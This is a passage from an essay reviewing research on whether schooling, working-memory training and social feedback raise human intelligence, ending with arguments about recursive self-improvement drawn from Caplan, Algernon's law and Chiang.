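| School-entry cutoff | Children of nearly the same age who are in different school years | 10 | 5.2 |

The average across all estimates was 3.4 points per year. The separate figures are more informative because they come from people at very different ages and stages of education, and because each study design has its own weakness.

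Controlling for earlier IQ is only as accurate as the earlier test. Suppose two girls both score 110 at the age of eleven. One would normally score 115 but had a headache, and the other would normally score 105 but guessed well. The first girl is more likely to go to university, and at forty she will probably get the higher score. A researcher who knows only that both scored 110 will attribute the difference to university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this objection to the evidence on higher education, and the estimated effect shrinks once the analysis allows for unreliable tests. The objection is serious because the original estimate was only 1.2 points. It doesn't apply to the other two designs, which don't use an earlier test.

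The school-entry design compares children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. If the cutoff is 1 September, a child who turns five on 31 August starts school that autumn, while one born a day later waits another year. At ten, they are practically the same age, but the first has had an extra year of lessons. In the best-known study of this kind, Sorel Cahan and Nora Cohen tested about 12,000 Israeli children. Schooling raised scores on all twelve tests, and a year of schooling had about twice the effect of a year of age.

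Some parents get round the cutoff, for instance by holding back a child who doesn't seem ready, so the children in the two school years may differ in other ways. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob left out five studies that hadn't explicitly dealt with such problems. A bigger problem is that many of the tests covered what schools teach. A year of school added 6.2 points on tests of reading, arithmetic, science and the like, and 3.8 points on the others. So part of the 5.2-point gain comes from children doing better at subjects such as arithmetic because they had been taught more of them, but that doesn't explain the 3.8-point gain on the other tests.

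Researchers often publish impressive results and leave disappointing ones unpublished, which can inflate an average. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob looked for signs of this in four ways and found little. Adjusting for it lowered the three estimates to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points.

### Norway's two extra years

Studying changes in the law is perhaps the most convincing of the three designs, because pupils don't choose when a government passes a law. Brinch and Galloway (2012), in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores*, studied a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. Municipalities adopted it in different years between 1955 and 1972. Almost all Norwegian men took an intelligence test for the army at about 19, so there were scores from before and after the reform for most of the country.

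Brinch and Galloway used the scores of 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958. Scores were rising everywhere, so to estimate the reform's effect they compared the rise in municipalities that adopted it in a given year with the rise in those that didn't. Scores rose 0.6 IQ points more in the municipalities that adopted the reform.

That sounds small, but most boys would have stayed on anyway, and the reform added only 0.16 years to the average boy's schooling. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a full extra year:

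0.603 / 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points.

Allowing for sampling error, the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 5.5 points per year. Simply comparing men who had more schooling with men who had less gives 5.1. If 3.7 is right, a bit over a quarter of that association comes from more able boys staying in school longer, and the rest is the effect of schooling.

Brinch and Galloway also checked whether something else about these municipalities could have produced the result. They repeated the calculation as if the reform had come two years earlier, and then two years later, and found no detectable effect in either case. They found no signs that families had moved to get their sons into the new schools or keep them out.

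As they acknowledge, the division rests on the doubtful assumption that the reform raised scores only by keeping boys in school longer. The reform also introduced a standard academic curriculum. If this improved lessons for boys who would have stayed on anyway, some of the 0.6 points came from better rather than longer schooling, and 3.7 is too high an estimate for an extra year. The 0.6 points would still be an effect of education.

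Using genes instead of laws gives a similar answer. Some genetic variants are more common among people who spend longer in education, and because children inherit their parents' variants more or less at random, researchers can treat them as a natural experiment. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports that each year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and that intelligence has an effect of about the same size on education. The method is imperfect because a variant might keep people in school by making them more intelligent.

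Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. In Brazil, Guatemala, the Philippines and South Africa, adults who had completed a certain level of schooling scored 9 to 16 points higher than those who hadn't, according to *Early-life stature, preschool cognitive development, schooling attainment, and cognitive functioning in adulthood*. Part of that gap is selection, but schooling still predicted adult IQ after the researchers controlled for childhood IQ.

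Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the effects of successive years of school add up, and they thought the later years might well bring less. Multiplying the figure of three or four points by twelve years of school may therefore overstate the total effect. It would credit education with about forty points, the difference between an average person and one who scores 60.

### Swedish conscripts

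The Swedish army's test gave each man four scores, rather than the single score given by Norway's. In *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012) used the four scores to ask whether schooling raises fluid ability as well as crystallized ability.

Nearly every Swedish man had to report to an enlistment centre at around 18. The army tried to choose a date close to his birthday, but it also had to fill trains and buses and stay within the capacity of six regional offices. In effect, it picked the date at random after accounting for his birthday, his parish and sometimes the year he expected to finish school. Carlsson and colleagues confirmed that, after allowing for these factors, boys with early and late dates had similar school grades and similar parents.

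If two boys share a birthday and the army tests one just before the ten-week summer holiday and the other just after it, the second boy is ten weeks older when tested but has had no more lessons. If the army instead tests them in early September and mid-November, the second boy is still ten weeks older, but he has also had about fifty more days of school. By comparing many such cases, the researchers could separate the effect of school from the effect of getting older.

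Two of the tests, one on synonyms and one on illustrated technical problems, measured crystallized ability. Among 128,617 pupils on the academic track, ten more days of school raised scores by 1.1% of a standard deviation on synonyms and 0.8% on technical comprehension. Over a 180-day school year, that comes to about three IQ points on the first test and two on the second. Ten extra days of holiday made almost no difference.

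The fluid tests were the metal-folding task and a set of logic problems. Older boys did slightly better on these, but it didn't matter whether they had spent the extra days in school or out of it. The published version, by Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues (2015), has the same pattern.

This is strong evidence that schooling can raise crystallized ability without raising fluid ability, but it covers a narrow case. The boys had all had over ten years of school, and their schooling differed by only weeks or months. If lessons affect fluid ability mainly in the first years of school, or only after a long delay, this design would miss it. Carlsson and colleagues also warn that their estimates for fluid ability aren't precise enough for firm conclusions.

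Other studies do find fluid gains. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) applied the birthday method to 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved crystallized ability, fluid ability and working memory (the capacity to keep information in mind while using it). When Ritchie and Tucker-Drob sorted the studies of policy changes by type of test, an extra year of school raised scores by 2.3 points on fluid tests and 1.0 on crystallized ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Does schooling have lasting effects on cognitive function?*, Gorman (2023) studied people in England and Wales whom a 1972 law had kept in school until 16. Their working memory was better by a third to a half of a standard deviation, but there was little sign of improvement in verbal fluency or numeracy, which is nearly the reverse of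 the Swedish result.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in who got the extra schooling. A law that raises the school-leaving age affects teenagers who wanted to leave, while the teenagers in the Swedish sample were preparing for university. An extra year of lessons might improve reasoning more in the first group, who would probably have gone into routine jobs otherwise.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also used "fluid" broadly, for any test that people could do without outside knowledge, including tests of memory and speed. A pupil who has learned to group digits in threes will remember more of them, and this skill will raise her fluid score. Schooling does affect scores on fluid tests, but a higher score doesn't guarantee better reasoning on unfamiliar problems in general.

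### Whether schooling reaches *g*

In 1927, Charles Spearman wrote that education mainly influences specific abilities and normally has little if any effect on *g*. Few researchers had tested this before Ritchie, Bates and Deary did. Their study followed up on a 1947 survey in which almost every 11-year-old in Scotland took an intelligence test on the same day. Decades later, researchers traced some of these people, and 1,091 of them took ten tests of reasoning, memory, speed and other abilities at about age 70.

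Ritchie and colleagues compared three models of how education might be connected to the ten scores, all of which allowed for IQ at 11.

In model A, education affects *g*, and *g* affects test scores, so a year of schooling must raise scores on every test in proportion to the test's *g* loading. Model B keeps this route and adds direct effects of education on particular tests. In model C, education affects particular tests directly and does not affect *g*. It might, for example, improve someone's memory for stories but not for digits.

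All three models fitted the data reasonably well, but C fitted best. The researchers compared them using the Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra link in the model, so lower is better. Model A scored 53,515, B 53,506 and C 53,496. Only the differences matter, and C's margins of 10 over B and 19 over A count as fairly strong support for it. The order stayed the same when the researchers varied the details of the models.

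In model C, education had direct links to seven of the ten tests, the strongest being with a test of remembering stories. The three without a direct link were repeating digits backwards, putting jumbled letters and numbers in order, and remembering sequences of positions. These three correlated with all the other tests, so if education had raised *g*, scores on them should have risen too. In earlier work on the same people, Ritchie and his colleagues also found no association between education and reaction time.

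*Contribution of IQ in young adulthood to the associations of education* reports that education accounted for 7.6% of the variation in *g* among older people, and 3.6% after adjusting for their earlier IQ. This is compatible with education improving scores on only some of the tests, because researchers calculate *g* from test scores and even those gains would raise it a little. Model A also had a clear link from education to *g*, and only the comparison with Model C showed that the link was unnecessary.

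The Scottish result also has limitations. The final tests came more than fifty years after education, so a general benefit could have faded. There was only one test at 11, so the researchers couldn't measure how much each person's *g* had changed. They had no natural experiment either, and relied on controlling for earlier IQ, the design most open to the problem of the girl with the headache. Gorman found a clear gain in working memory, but the three Scottish tests that education didn't improve were mostly tests of working memory. The researchers may have used the term differently, or one of the two studies may be wrong.

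Model C is evidence that schooling does not act through a single common cause, but it still links education to seven of the ten tests, which is a fairly broad effect. Schooling could improve many skills separately, just as gym machines for the arms, legs and back can make somebody stronger nearly all over, though none works on strength in general. Ritchie and colleagues add that the *g* in model C is not quite the same factor as the one in model A, because in model C education accounts for some of what the tests have in common.

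Ritchie and Tucker-Drob couldn't determine in their larger review whether education improves *g* or specific skills, because the great majority of the studies reported scores on separate tests and didn't extract *g*. The only direct comparison here is therefore one study of elderly Scots. Its results suggest that education improves specific skills, as do the data from Swedish conscripts, but the studies of younger children make this conclusion less certain.

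How much this matters for the claim depends on how we define general intelligence. Legg and Hutter's measure counts how well an agent achieves its goals across many environments. People who can read, calculate and follow a written argument can achieve more in many settings than they could without these skills, so by that standard schooling does raise general intelligence, whatever its effect on *g*. By Chollet's definition, schooling raises general intelligence only if it makes people more efficient at learning new things. None of these studies tested this directly by timing schooled and unschooled people as they learned the same new subject. Fluid tests come closest, but their results conflict.

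### How long the gains last

Children who attend special preschool programmes often gain several IQ points but lose most of the advantage by early adulthood. The gains from ordinary schooling seem to last longer. In the policy-change studies, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no sign that the effect declined with age. The estimated gain per year of schooling was 1.7 points at age 18 and 2.4 at age 71, which is no real difference. In the studies that controlled for earlier IQ, the effect fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83, though some effect remained among people in their eighties. They found no study with the school-entry design, which produced the largest gains, that followed the children into adulthood. Much of the 5.2-point gain in those studies may therefore disappear as the other children catch up.

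It isn't clear why an extra year of school at 15 should still affect intelligence at 70. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob mention that people with more education may get more complicated jobs, which keep them in practice. If so, their careers account for part of the lasting effect.

Education also seems to affect the level of ability in old age more than the rate at which it falls. *Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging* found that each extra year of education was associated with scores about 0.065 standard deviations higher on visual and spatial tasks, and about twice that on tests of knowledge. The larger difference for knowledge would be expected if school mostly builds crystallized ability. However, these are only associations, and some of the difference presumably reflects who stayed in school.

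People with higher IQs tend to do better at work and live longer, but Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had tested whether IQ points gained through education bring these benefits. If a girl gains three points because she has learned more words, we can't assume that she will perform like someone who always scored three points higher.

### Training working memory

If school improves general intelligence at all, it does so as a by-product of teaching particular subjects. A more direct approach would be to find a basic capacity that all reasoning depends on and exercise it. If this worked, a person could improve her ability to think about anything by training at a computer. That would be much closer to how people imagine a machine improving itself.

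Working memory looked like the right capacity to train. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires keeping several pieces of it in mind and seeing how they are related, and people who can hold more items in mind tend to reason better. *Enhancing Intelligence* gives the rationale for the training: if the same limit constrains memory and reasoning, raising it should improve both, even though the tasks look nothing alike.

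The usual exercise is the n-back task. The computer presents a series of items, and you say whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. If n is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the third letter is a match. When you do well, n goes up. In the "dual" version, you follow two series at once, such as spoken letters and positions on a screen.

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that this exercise raised fluid intelligence. Their participants trained for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days, and took tests of reasoning with abstract patterns before and afterwards. By the account in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, those who trained improved more than those who didn't, and training explained 7% of the variance in performance on the reasoning tests. The participants had never practised these tests, so this was far transfer, meaning improvement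 on tasks unlike the training. (*Working Memory Training in Schizophrenia and Healthy Populations* contrasts it with near transfer, to other tests of memory.)

The comparison groups in that study did no training, which makes the result uncertain. People who have spent weeks on a demanding brain exercise may expect to do better on the second test and try harder. Later researchers gave the comparison group an equally demanding task. In *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, one group of young adults did 20 sessions of dual n-back and another did 20 sessions of attention training. Each group got much better at its own task and was still better six months later. Neither improved more than an untrained group on any other test, including tests of fluid intelligence, reading, speed and even working memory.

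Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, also found no benefit. They randomly assigned 57 people, aged 30 to 60, to five weeks of n-back or processing-speed training. With so few participants, they could have missed a small effect, but their further analysis suggested there was none.

Reviews of the whole literature have mostly been discouraging. Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, in which training improved working memory and closely related tasks but didn't appear to help with reasoning or arithmetic. They also cite a 2014 meta-analysis of training in older adults as contrary evidence. *How to build better memory training games* is more optimistic and lists a wide range of benefits, including better fluid reasoning. It acknowledges that not every study finds far transfer, and suggests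 that training schedules, choice of tests and individual differences may explain some of the failures. They may, but having so many possible explanations makes it difficult to say what result would count as evidence against the training.

Practising n-back probably makes people better at n-back and perhaps at a few similar tasks. This fits Ritchie and colleagues' account of education as training in particular abilities.

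But the training experiments were much shorter than a year of school. Nineteen sessions of 25 minutes come to about eight hours, while 180 school days with five hours of lessons a day come to 900. If Norwegian boys gained 3.7 points from 900 hours, eight hours at the same rate would yield about 0.03 points, which no experiment could detect. The studies therefore refute the hope of a quick way to raise general intelligence, but they were too short to show whether a slow one exists. Even if n-back had worked, it would only partly have been self-improvement, since psychologists designed the exercise and the trainees carried it out.

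### Rising scores across generations

Over the twentieth century, whole populations got better at intelligence tests. This is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who in 1987 documented large gains in 14 countries. The usual figure is about three IQ points per decade, but it varies from place to place. *Differences and secular trends in childhood IQ trajectories in Guatemala City* reports a rise of about 1.4 points per decade among 11-year-olds there, and Brinch and Galloway found a rise of about two among the Norwegian men they studied.

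*Inequality, Education, Workforce Preparedness, and Complex Problem Solving* treats the effect as evidence that general ability can change. The stability of IQ doesn't rule this out, because it concerns how people rank against one another, and the ranking would stay the same if everybody gained ten points. In one study, IQ at 11 correlated at 0.54 with IQ at 90. This kind of stability is one reason many people have believed that general ability can't change.

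So the stability of IQ doesn't prevent a general rise. Researchers dispute whether the rise was in *g*, and one way to find out is to see which tests improved most. If people had gained in *g*, scores should have risen most on the tests with the highest *g* loadings. A 2013 meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, which Ritchie and colleagues cite, found that the abilities that improved most tended to have lower loadings. This evidence suggests that later generations acquired particular skills that happen to appear in IQ tests.

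However, Flynn found some of the largest gains on tests of abstract patterns, which contain almost nothing that schools teach directly, so these gains are hard to explain as added knowledge alone. They may not be gains in *g* either, because habits such as sorting things into categories and looking for a rule can improve performance on many of these puzzles.

Schooling accounts for some of the rise. Norwegian scores rose by about 1.6 points across the nine birth years that Brinch and Galloway examined, and the reform accounted for 0.6 of those points, or over a third. Ritchie and colleagues think the two findings are related: longer education may help drive the Flynn effect, and neither appears to raise *g*. The Norwegian figure applies only to a short period in which a country suddenly lengthened compulsory schooling. The share could be much smaller elsewhere or at other times.

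The size of the rise is a reason to doubt that the scores measure only general intelligence. At three points per decade, scores rise by 18 points in sixty years. An average adult from the start of that period would score 82 by the standards of the end, lower than almost nine out of ten people in her grandchildren's generation. If the scores measured only general intelligence, most of our grandparents' generation would have struggled to learn what an ordinary person learns now. Yet they ran farms and businesses, and repaired their own machinery. It is more plausible that they had less practice with the kind of problem found in intelligence tests.

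## Feedback in human learning and where it stops

A child who can read can teach herself from books, and a student who knows algebra will find physics easier. So what people gain from education helps them gain more, at least for a while. But nobody's learning has kept accelerating, so something must weaken or interrupt the feedback. According to an old argument, though, the feedback should never have started, because nobody can learn anything truly new.

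### Whether anyone can learn something new

In Plato's *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how you can look for something when you don't know what it is. If you know it, you have no need to look, and if you don't, you won't recognise it when you find it. Socrates responds by questioning a slave boy who has never studied geometry. He asks the boy to find the side of a square with twice the area of a square two feet on each side. The boy tries four feet, which gives sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then three, which gives nine. After more questions, he sees that the diagonal of the original square is the side he needs. Socrates concludes that the boy was remembering what his soul knew before birth.

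A less extravagant explanation is that people usually know something about what they are looking for, and this is often enough for them to recognise it. A woman may have no idea which whole number has a square of 1,369, but she can test candidates by squaring them, so she will recognise 37 when she gets to it.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the puzzle a harder form in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and later papers. Psychologists often describe learning a concept as guessing and testing. Suppose an experimenter calls some cards "daxes", and a girl has to work out what the word means. She guesses that a dax is a card that is either green or square, and more cards confirm it. But to make this guess, she must already have been able to think of a card as green or square, so she has learned only which word goes with that thought. If people learn all concepts like this, learning can never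 give them a richer stock of concepts than they started with. Fodor concluded that most of the concepts we express in single words must be innate. His critics were amused that these seemed to include the concept of a carburettor.

Even if Fodor is right, his conclusion threatens self-improvement less than it appears to. Twenty-six letters and some punctuation are enough to write any English novel, but knowing the alphabet is far from having written *Middlemarch*. A person's basic concepts might likewise stay the same while she combined them into thoughts that no one had managed before.

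The educational psychologist Carl Bereiter took the paradox more seriously. In *Toward a Solution of the Learning Paradox* (1985), he accepted that it is a problem for anyone who thinks children build complex ideas by their own mental effort, because a plan for building an idea would have to be as complex as the idea itself. He answered that children have other resources. They try things by chance and keep what works, much as in Ashby's method of combining variety with selection, and they imitate. A boy can tie a bow fifty times by copying his father before he sees why it holds. This shows that a learner doesn't always need a plan, but it doesn't explain how children acquire any particular concept.

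The psychologist Susan Carey gives a detailed example in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Babies can keep track of three or four objects at once and roughly tell large collections apart, such as eight dots from sixteen. Neither ability lets them think of exactly seven. At about two, many children learn to recite "one, two, three, four, five" as they would a nursery rhyme. If you ask such a child for three toys, she may grab a handful. Over the next year or so, she learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three", often with months in between. Then she seems to grasp that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. After that, she can count out seven biscuits. Carey calls this bootstrapping. The child memorises the list before its words mean much to her, then uses it to hold the meanings as she works them out.

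A follower of Fodor can reply that the child must already have been able to think "one more". The psychologist Lance Rips and his colleagues object that the first few number words also fit other patterns. From what the child has seen, the numbers might start again after ten, as the hours do after twelve. These are reasonable objections to Carey's claim that the concept is new, but a four-year-old can still do something she couldn't do at two, after combining several simpler abilities with a list of words she learned from adults.

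### Abilities that help each other grow

If simple abilities can combine to produce a new one, they might also help one another grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, use this idea to explain *g*. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism, a term biologists use for species that benefit each other.

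In their model, each ability xᵢ grows according to

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, summed over all the other abilities j.

Here aᵢ sets how fast the ability grows, Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach on its own, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Without the second part of the equation, growth is fast at first, slows as the ability nears its ceiling, and stops there. With it, each ability rises above its own ceiling. Growth stops when

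xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

Take two equal abilities, each with a ceiling of 1 when alone, and let c be the strength of the coupling between them. Both settle at the value where x = 1 + cx, so

x = 1/(1 − c).

Both abilities settle at 1.25 if c is 0.2 and at 2 if c is 0.5. These values match the sum of a series of improvements with a constant gain below 1. If c is 1 or more, the abilities grow without limit, which van der Maas and colleagues call unrealistic and advise modellers to avoid.

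Suppose c is 0.5 and a girl has a ceiling of 1.5 for memory but only 1 for reasoning. Her memory settles at 2.67 and her reasoning at 2.33, while someone with a ceiling of 1 for both abilities settles at 2 for both. Her only natural advantage is in memory, but she ends up better at both. Across many people, this makes the two abilities correlate even if their ceilings are unrelated.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each and unrelated ceilings. With no coupling, the correlations between abilities were close to zero. With every coupling at 0.05, they were around 0.5, and a single common factor fitted the scores well. So *g* can appear in the statistics even when no single thing inside people corresponds to it. (The researchers would still call this general intelligence, as long as nobody takes it for a single underlying capacity.)

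The average ceiling in this simulation was 3. Fifteen other abilities boosted each one, with a total coupling of 0.75, so the abilities leveled off at around 12, four times what they would have reached alone. With every coupling at 0.06, they would reach ten times their ceilings, and above about 0.067 they would grow without limit.

The model also suggests why it is so hard to raise general intelligence by training one capacity. If all sixteen abilities have settled at 12 and you raise one ceiling from 3 to 4, that ability rises to about 13.1, but the others reach only about 12.2. This small general benefit may be why the working-memory experiments found so little. A head start doesn't change where an ability settles, and neither does faster growth. To raise the final level, you would have to raise the ceilings or strengthen the couplings.

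We can't learn from the model why human abilities stop growing, because the researchers built ceilings into it. They chose this type of equation because they knew that intelligence levels off, and they attribute the ceilings mainly to biological limits such as the speed of neurons.

### Vocabulary and reasoning

Researchers can't tell from correlations alone whether mutualism is right, so they have to follow people over time and see whether those who start out better at one thing improve more at another.

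In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test and a test of reasoning with abstract patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took both tests again. The researchers compared three explanations of how the scores changed. The first is that a single general ability grows and raises both scores. The second, investment theory, is that people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but vocabulary doesn't help reasoning. The third, mutualism, is that each helps the other.

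The mutualist model fitted best of the three. The researchers calculated that it was about 20 million times more likely than its rivals to be the best model, even after a penalty for its greater complexity.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) repeated the analysis with 227 children tested at about six, seven and eight. Kievit had predicted stronger couplings at this age because children develop faster. The table gives the results in standard deviations. For example, teenagers and young adults who scored one standard deviation higher in vocabulary gained 0.20 standard deviations more in reasoning.

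| Group | Effect of vocabulary on gains in reasoning | Effect of reasoning on gains in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 14 to 25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ages 6 to 7 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Ages 7 to 8 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

All the effects are larger in the children, although the differences in the last column could be due to chance. To check that their method wasn't biased towards mutualism, the researchers simulated 1,000 datasets in which a single general ability was responsible, and the method identified it correctly in 999. A third study, *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, found effects of 0.13 to 0.28 between the ages of 7 and 13, in a group that included children with language disorders.

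None of these researchers tested whether changing a child's vocabulary changed her reasoning. Parents who talk to their children a lot might improve both, vocabulary sooner. Gains in the two abilities were also more strongly correlated than the couplings could explain, so something else was probably helping both. Mutualism fit the data better than its two rivals, but a better explanation might combine it with some general cause, as Kievit and colleagues think likely.

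The same studies show the feedback weakening. People who started with a high score on either test tended to gain less on that test, partly because an unusually high score often includes some luck, and partly because they had less room to improve. This effect was stronger in the older group. In the children, the researchers also looked for signs that a head start in vocabulary led to faster growth in it, but adding this effect to the model didn't improve the model.

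### Surroundings that raise ability

Feedback can also pass through a person's surroundings. Studies of relatives suggested that genes accounted for perhaps 75% of the differences in IQ between adults, leaving little for the environment to explain. But scores had risen by between 9 and 20 points in a generation, a rise known as the Flynn effect, and genes could not have changed that fast. *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Dickens and Flynn, 2001) resolves this paradox with a model in which surroundings affect ability, but ability also affects which surroundings people end up in.

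Flynn and Dickens (2001) explain the model with basketball. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he plays more and gets better. He is then more likely to make the school team and get a coach, who improves him further. His identical twin, growing up in another family, will probably go through much the same process. A researcher who compares the twins will credit their genes with everything they learned from practice and coaching. A child who is slightly better than average at schoolwork may likewise study more, visit the library and get into a higher class. Sauce and Matzel similarly argue in their review that standard measures of heritability overstate the effect of genes because they miss much of the interplay with the environment.

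Other people are part of our surroundings too, so a rise in average ability can cause a further rise, which Dickens and Flynn call the social multiplier. Suppose better schools raise everyone's IQ by 4 points, and each point on the average raises everyone by a further 0.8, because friends and employers come to expect more. The total rise, R, is then

R = 4 + 0.8R, so R = 20.

I chose these figures for simplicity, but Flynn and Dickens do conclude that plausible initial changes could have produced a 20-point gain in one generation.

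Mingroni objected that this reasoning is circular, because average IQ causes individual IQ, which causes average IQ. In *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, Dickens (2009) answers that these are simultaneous equations, which scientists routinely use when two things affect each other. Dickens is right, because only one value of R satisfies the equation above, even though R appears on both sides. Nothing has to cause itself either, since people respond to the abilities they have already seen in those around them.

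Mingroni made the better objection that height, head size and short-sightedness had also increased, which suggests a common biological cause. Dickens calls this the best argument his critics had made, but replies that Americans stopped getting taller in about 1952 while their scores kept rising. In Norway, height increased most among the tallest people, and IQ most among the lowest scorers. These replies weaken the case for a common cause, but they aren't direct evidence for a social multiplier. The model shows only that feedback could have produced the rise in scores.

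Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, adds that a model of this kind gives no reason to expect the largest gains on the tests with the highest *g* loadings. If so, the finding that scores rose most on tests with lower loadings is weaker evidence about general ability than it seemed.

Feedback of this strength multiplies a lasting change but not a temporary one. Suppose a preschool programme gives a girl 4 extra points and then ends, and each year her surroundings sustain only 0.8 of the previous year's advantage. She keeps 3.2 points after one year, 2.6 after two, and about 0.4 after ten, although feedback at the same rate turned a lasting gain of 4 points into 20. Flynn and Dickens offer this kind of explanation for why the benefits of enrichment programmes fade once children leave.

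### Why clever people don't make themselves cleverer

The economist Bryan Caplan argued against superintelligence in a blog post for Econlib (2013). He wrote that adults with high IQs typically don't get smarter over time, and neither do people who spend their lives studying intelligence. "If they can't do it, who can?" he asked. He added that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off.

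Some of Caplan's readers replied that people do make themselves more intelligent. One mentioned learning to study or rehearse music more effectively, and another counted pencil and paper, computers and well-run organisations. Others thought people couldn't do it, but for a reason that wouldn't apply to machines. jsalvatier wrote that clever people have no powerful way to modify how their brains work, whereas a machine might have access to its own source code, and also pointed out that a process can go very far before it levels off. Stephen Diamond later observed that Caplan's critics had divided into two camps.

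The two replies are compatible if we separate a person's methods from the brain that uses them. People can improve their methods, and some improvements help them find others. They have much less control over their memory, their speed of thought, or how many things they can keep in mind at once. Caplan's evidence counts against the idea that cleverness alone is enough for self-improvement, but it is much weaker evidence about what a clever person could do if she could redesign her brain.

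Improving one's methods also takes time. Suppose a woman studies for 1,000 hours a year and spends 200 hours finding a method that cuts her study time by a tenth. She recovers those hours in two years. If each further cut of a tenth takes twice as long to find as the last, she recovers the time spent on the second in a little over four years, on the third in about ten, and on the fourth in almost 22. Further searches would be worthwhile over a much longer life, but in a working life of forty years it is hardly worth looking for more than three improvements, which together let her learn about 37% faster than when she started.

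Meanwhile she gets older. Van der Maas and colleagues note that crystallized ability tends to keep improving in adulthood, but fluid ability peaks in early adulthood. By the time she has worked out the best way to study, she may be slower at solving unfamiliar problems than she was at 25. When she dies, whatever she hasn't taught or written down is lost, and her grandchildren still have to learn basics such as counting for themselves.

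A longer life wouldn't give her access to the design of her brain. Chiang (2021), in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, notes that scientists have mapped every connection between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still don't completely understand its behaviour. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Chiang also argues that if raising intelligence were like solving a puzzle, it should be easiest at the bottom of the scale. Yet none of the many people with IQs of 130 or even 160 has found a way to raise someone's IQ from 70 to 100.

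This is fair evidence that the problem is hard, but the difficulty may come from the brain rather than from intelligence. Evolution could try an enormous number of variations, but a person can't copy her brain, change the copy, and see whether it thinks better than the original. She can sleep more or drink less, but such changes mostly help her use the brain she already has.

### Algernon's law

We may still find a drug or simple operation that makes people much cleverer, but Algernon's law gives a general reason to doubt it. The writer Gwern Branwen discusses this law, which is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. In Yudkowsky's formulation, any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. If a simple change could have made our ancestors much more intelligent without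 any drawback, natural selection would probably have made it already. A pill that is supposed to do this therefore probably has a serious drawback or doesn't work.

The law doesn't rule out small improvements, or complicated ones that evolution couldn't reach one step at a time. Some enhancements may also have drawbacks that made our ancestors less likely to survive or reproduce but matter little to us. The brain uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest, so a brain that used more could have been fatal in a famine, but it would be no great problem for someone with a reliable food supply. Iodine supplements aren't a counterexample, since they only correct a deficiency.

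One reader of the Econlib post claimed that average human intelligence is the best for our environment, so a longer working memory would be as much of a hindrance as a shorter one. This goes well beyond the evidence, since a memory that suited people who gathered food needn't be ideal for people who write software. Another reader, Carl, pointed out that many genetic differences affect intelligence and nobody has all the favourable variants. Someone who did would presumably be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. This is one of the exceptions the law allows, because combining all the variants would be complicated.

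Algernon's law therefore helps explain why people haven't found an easy way to upgrade their brains, but it doesn't show that our brains are close to the best possible. It also doesn't apply to inventions such as writing, which no mutation could have produced.

### Numerals and wrenches

Inventions can outlive their inventors, so improvement can continue where an individual has to stop. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen to civilisation as a whole. In his view, people born ten thousand years ago could learn as well as we can, but we have ten thousand years of inventions to learn from. These include cognitive tools such as double-entry bookkeeping and Cartesian coordinates, and simple tools help people create more complicated ones.

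Chiang's main example is Arabic numerals. To multiply 23 by 14, you can multiply 23 by 10 and by 4, then add 230 and 92 to get 322. This is easy because the position of each digit shows whether it stands for units, tens or hundreds. In Roman numerals, the problem is XXIII times XIV, with no columns to work with. Someone using Arabic numerals would have a clear advantage in a multiplication contest, but Chiang wouldn't call her smarter, just as he wouldn't call someone stronger for tightening a bolt with a wrench while a rival has only pliers. To compare their strength, you have to give them both the same tool.

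He similarly says that Isaac Newton didn't make himself more intelligent by inventing calculus. Newton could solve new problems with it, but everybody else benefited more, because later mathematicians could use it to develop even more powerful techniques. The people who make one breakthrough usually don't make the next. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after they published the structure of DNA in 1953, but other people invented DNA sequencing and the later techniques that transformed the field. Hall's argument about the scientific community rests on much the same observation.

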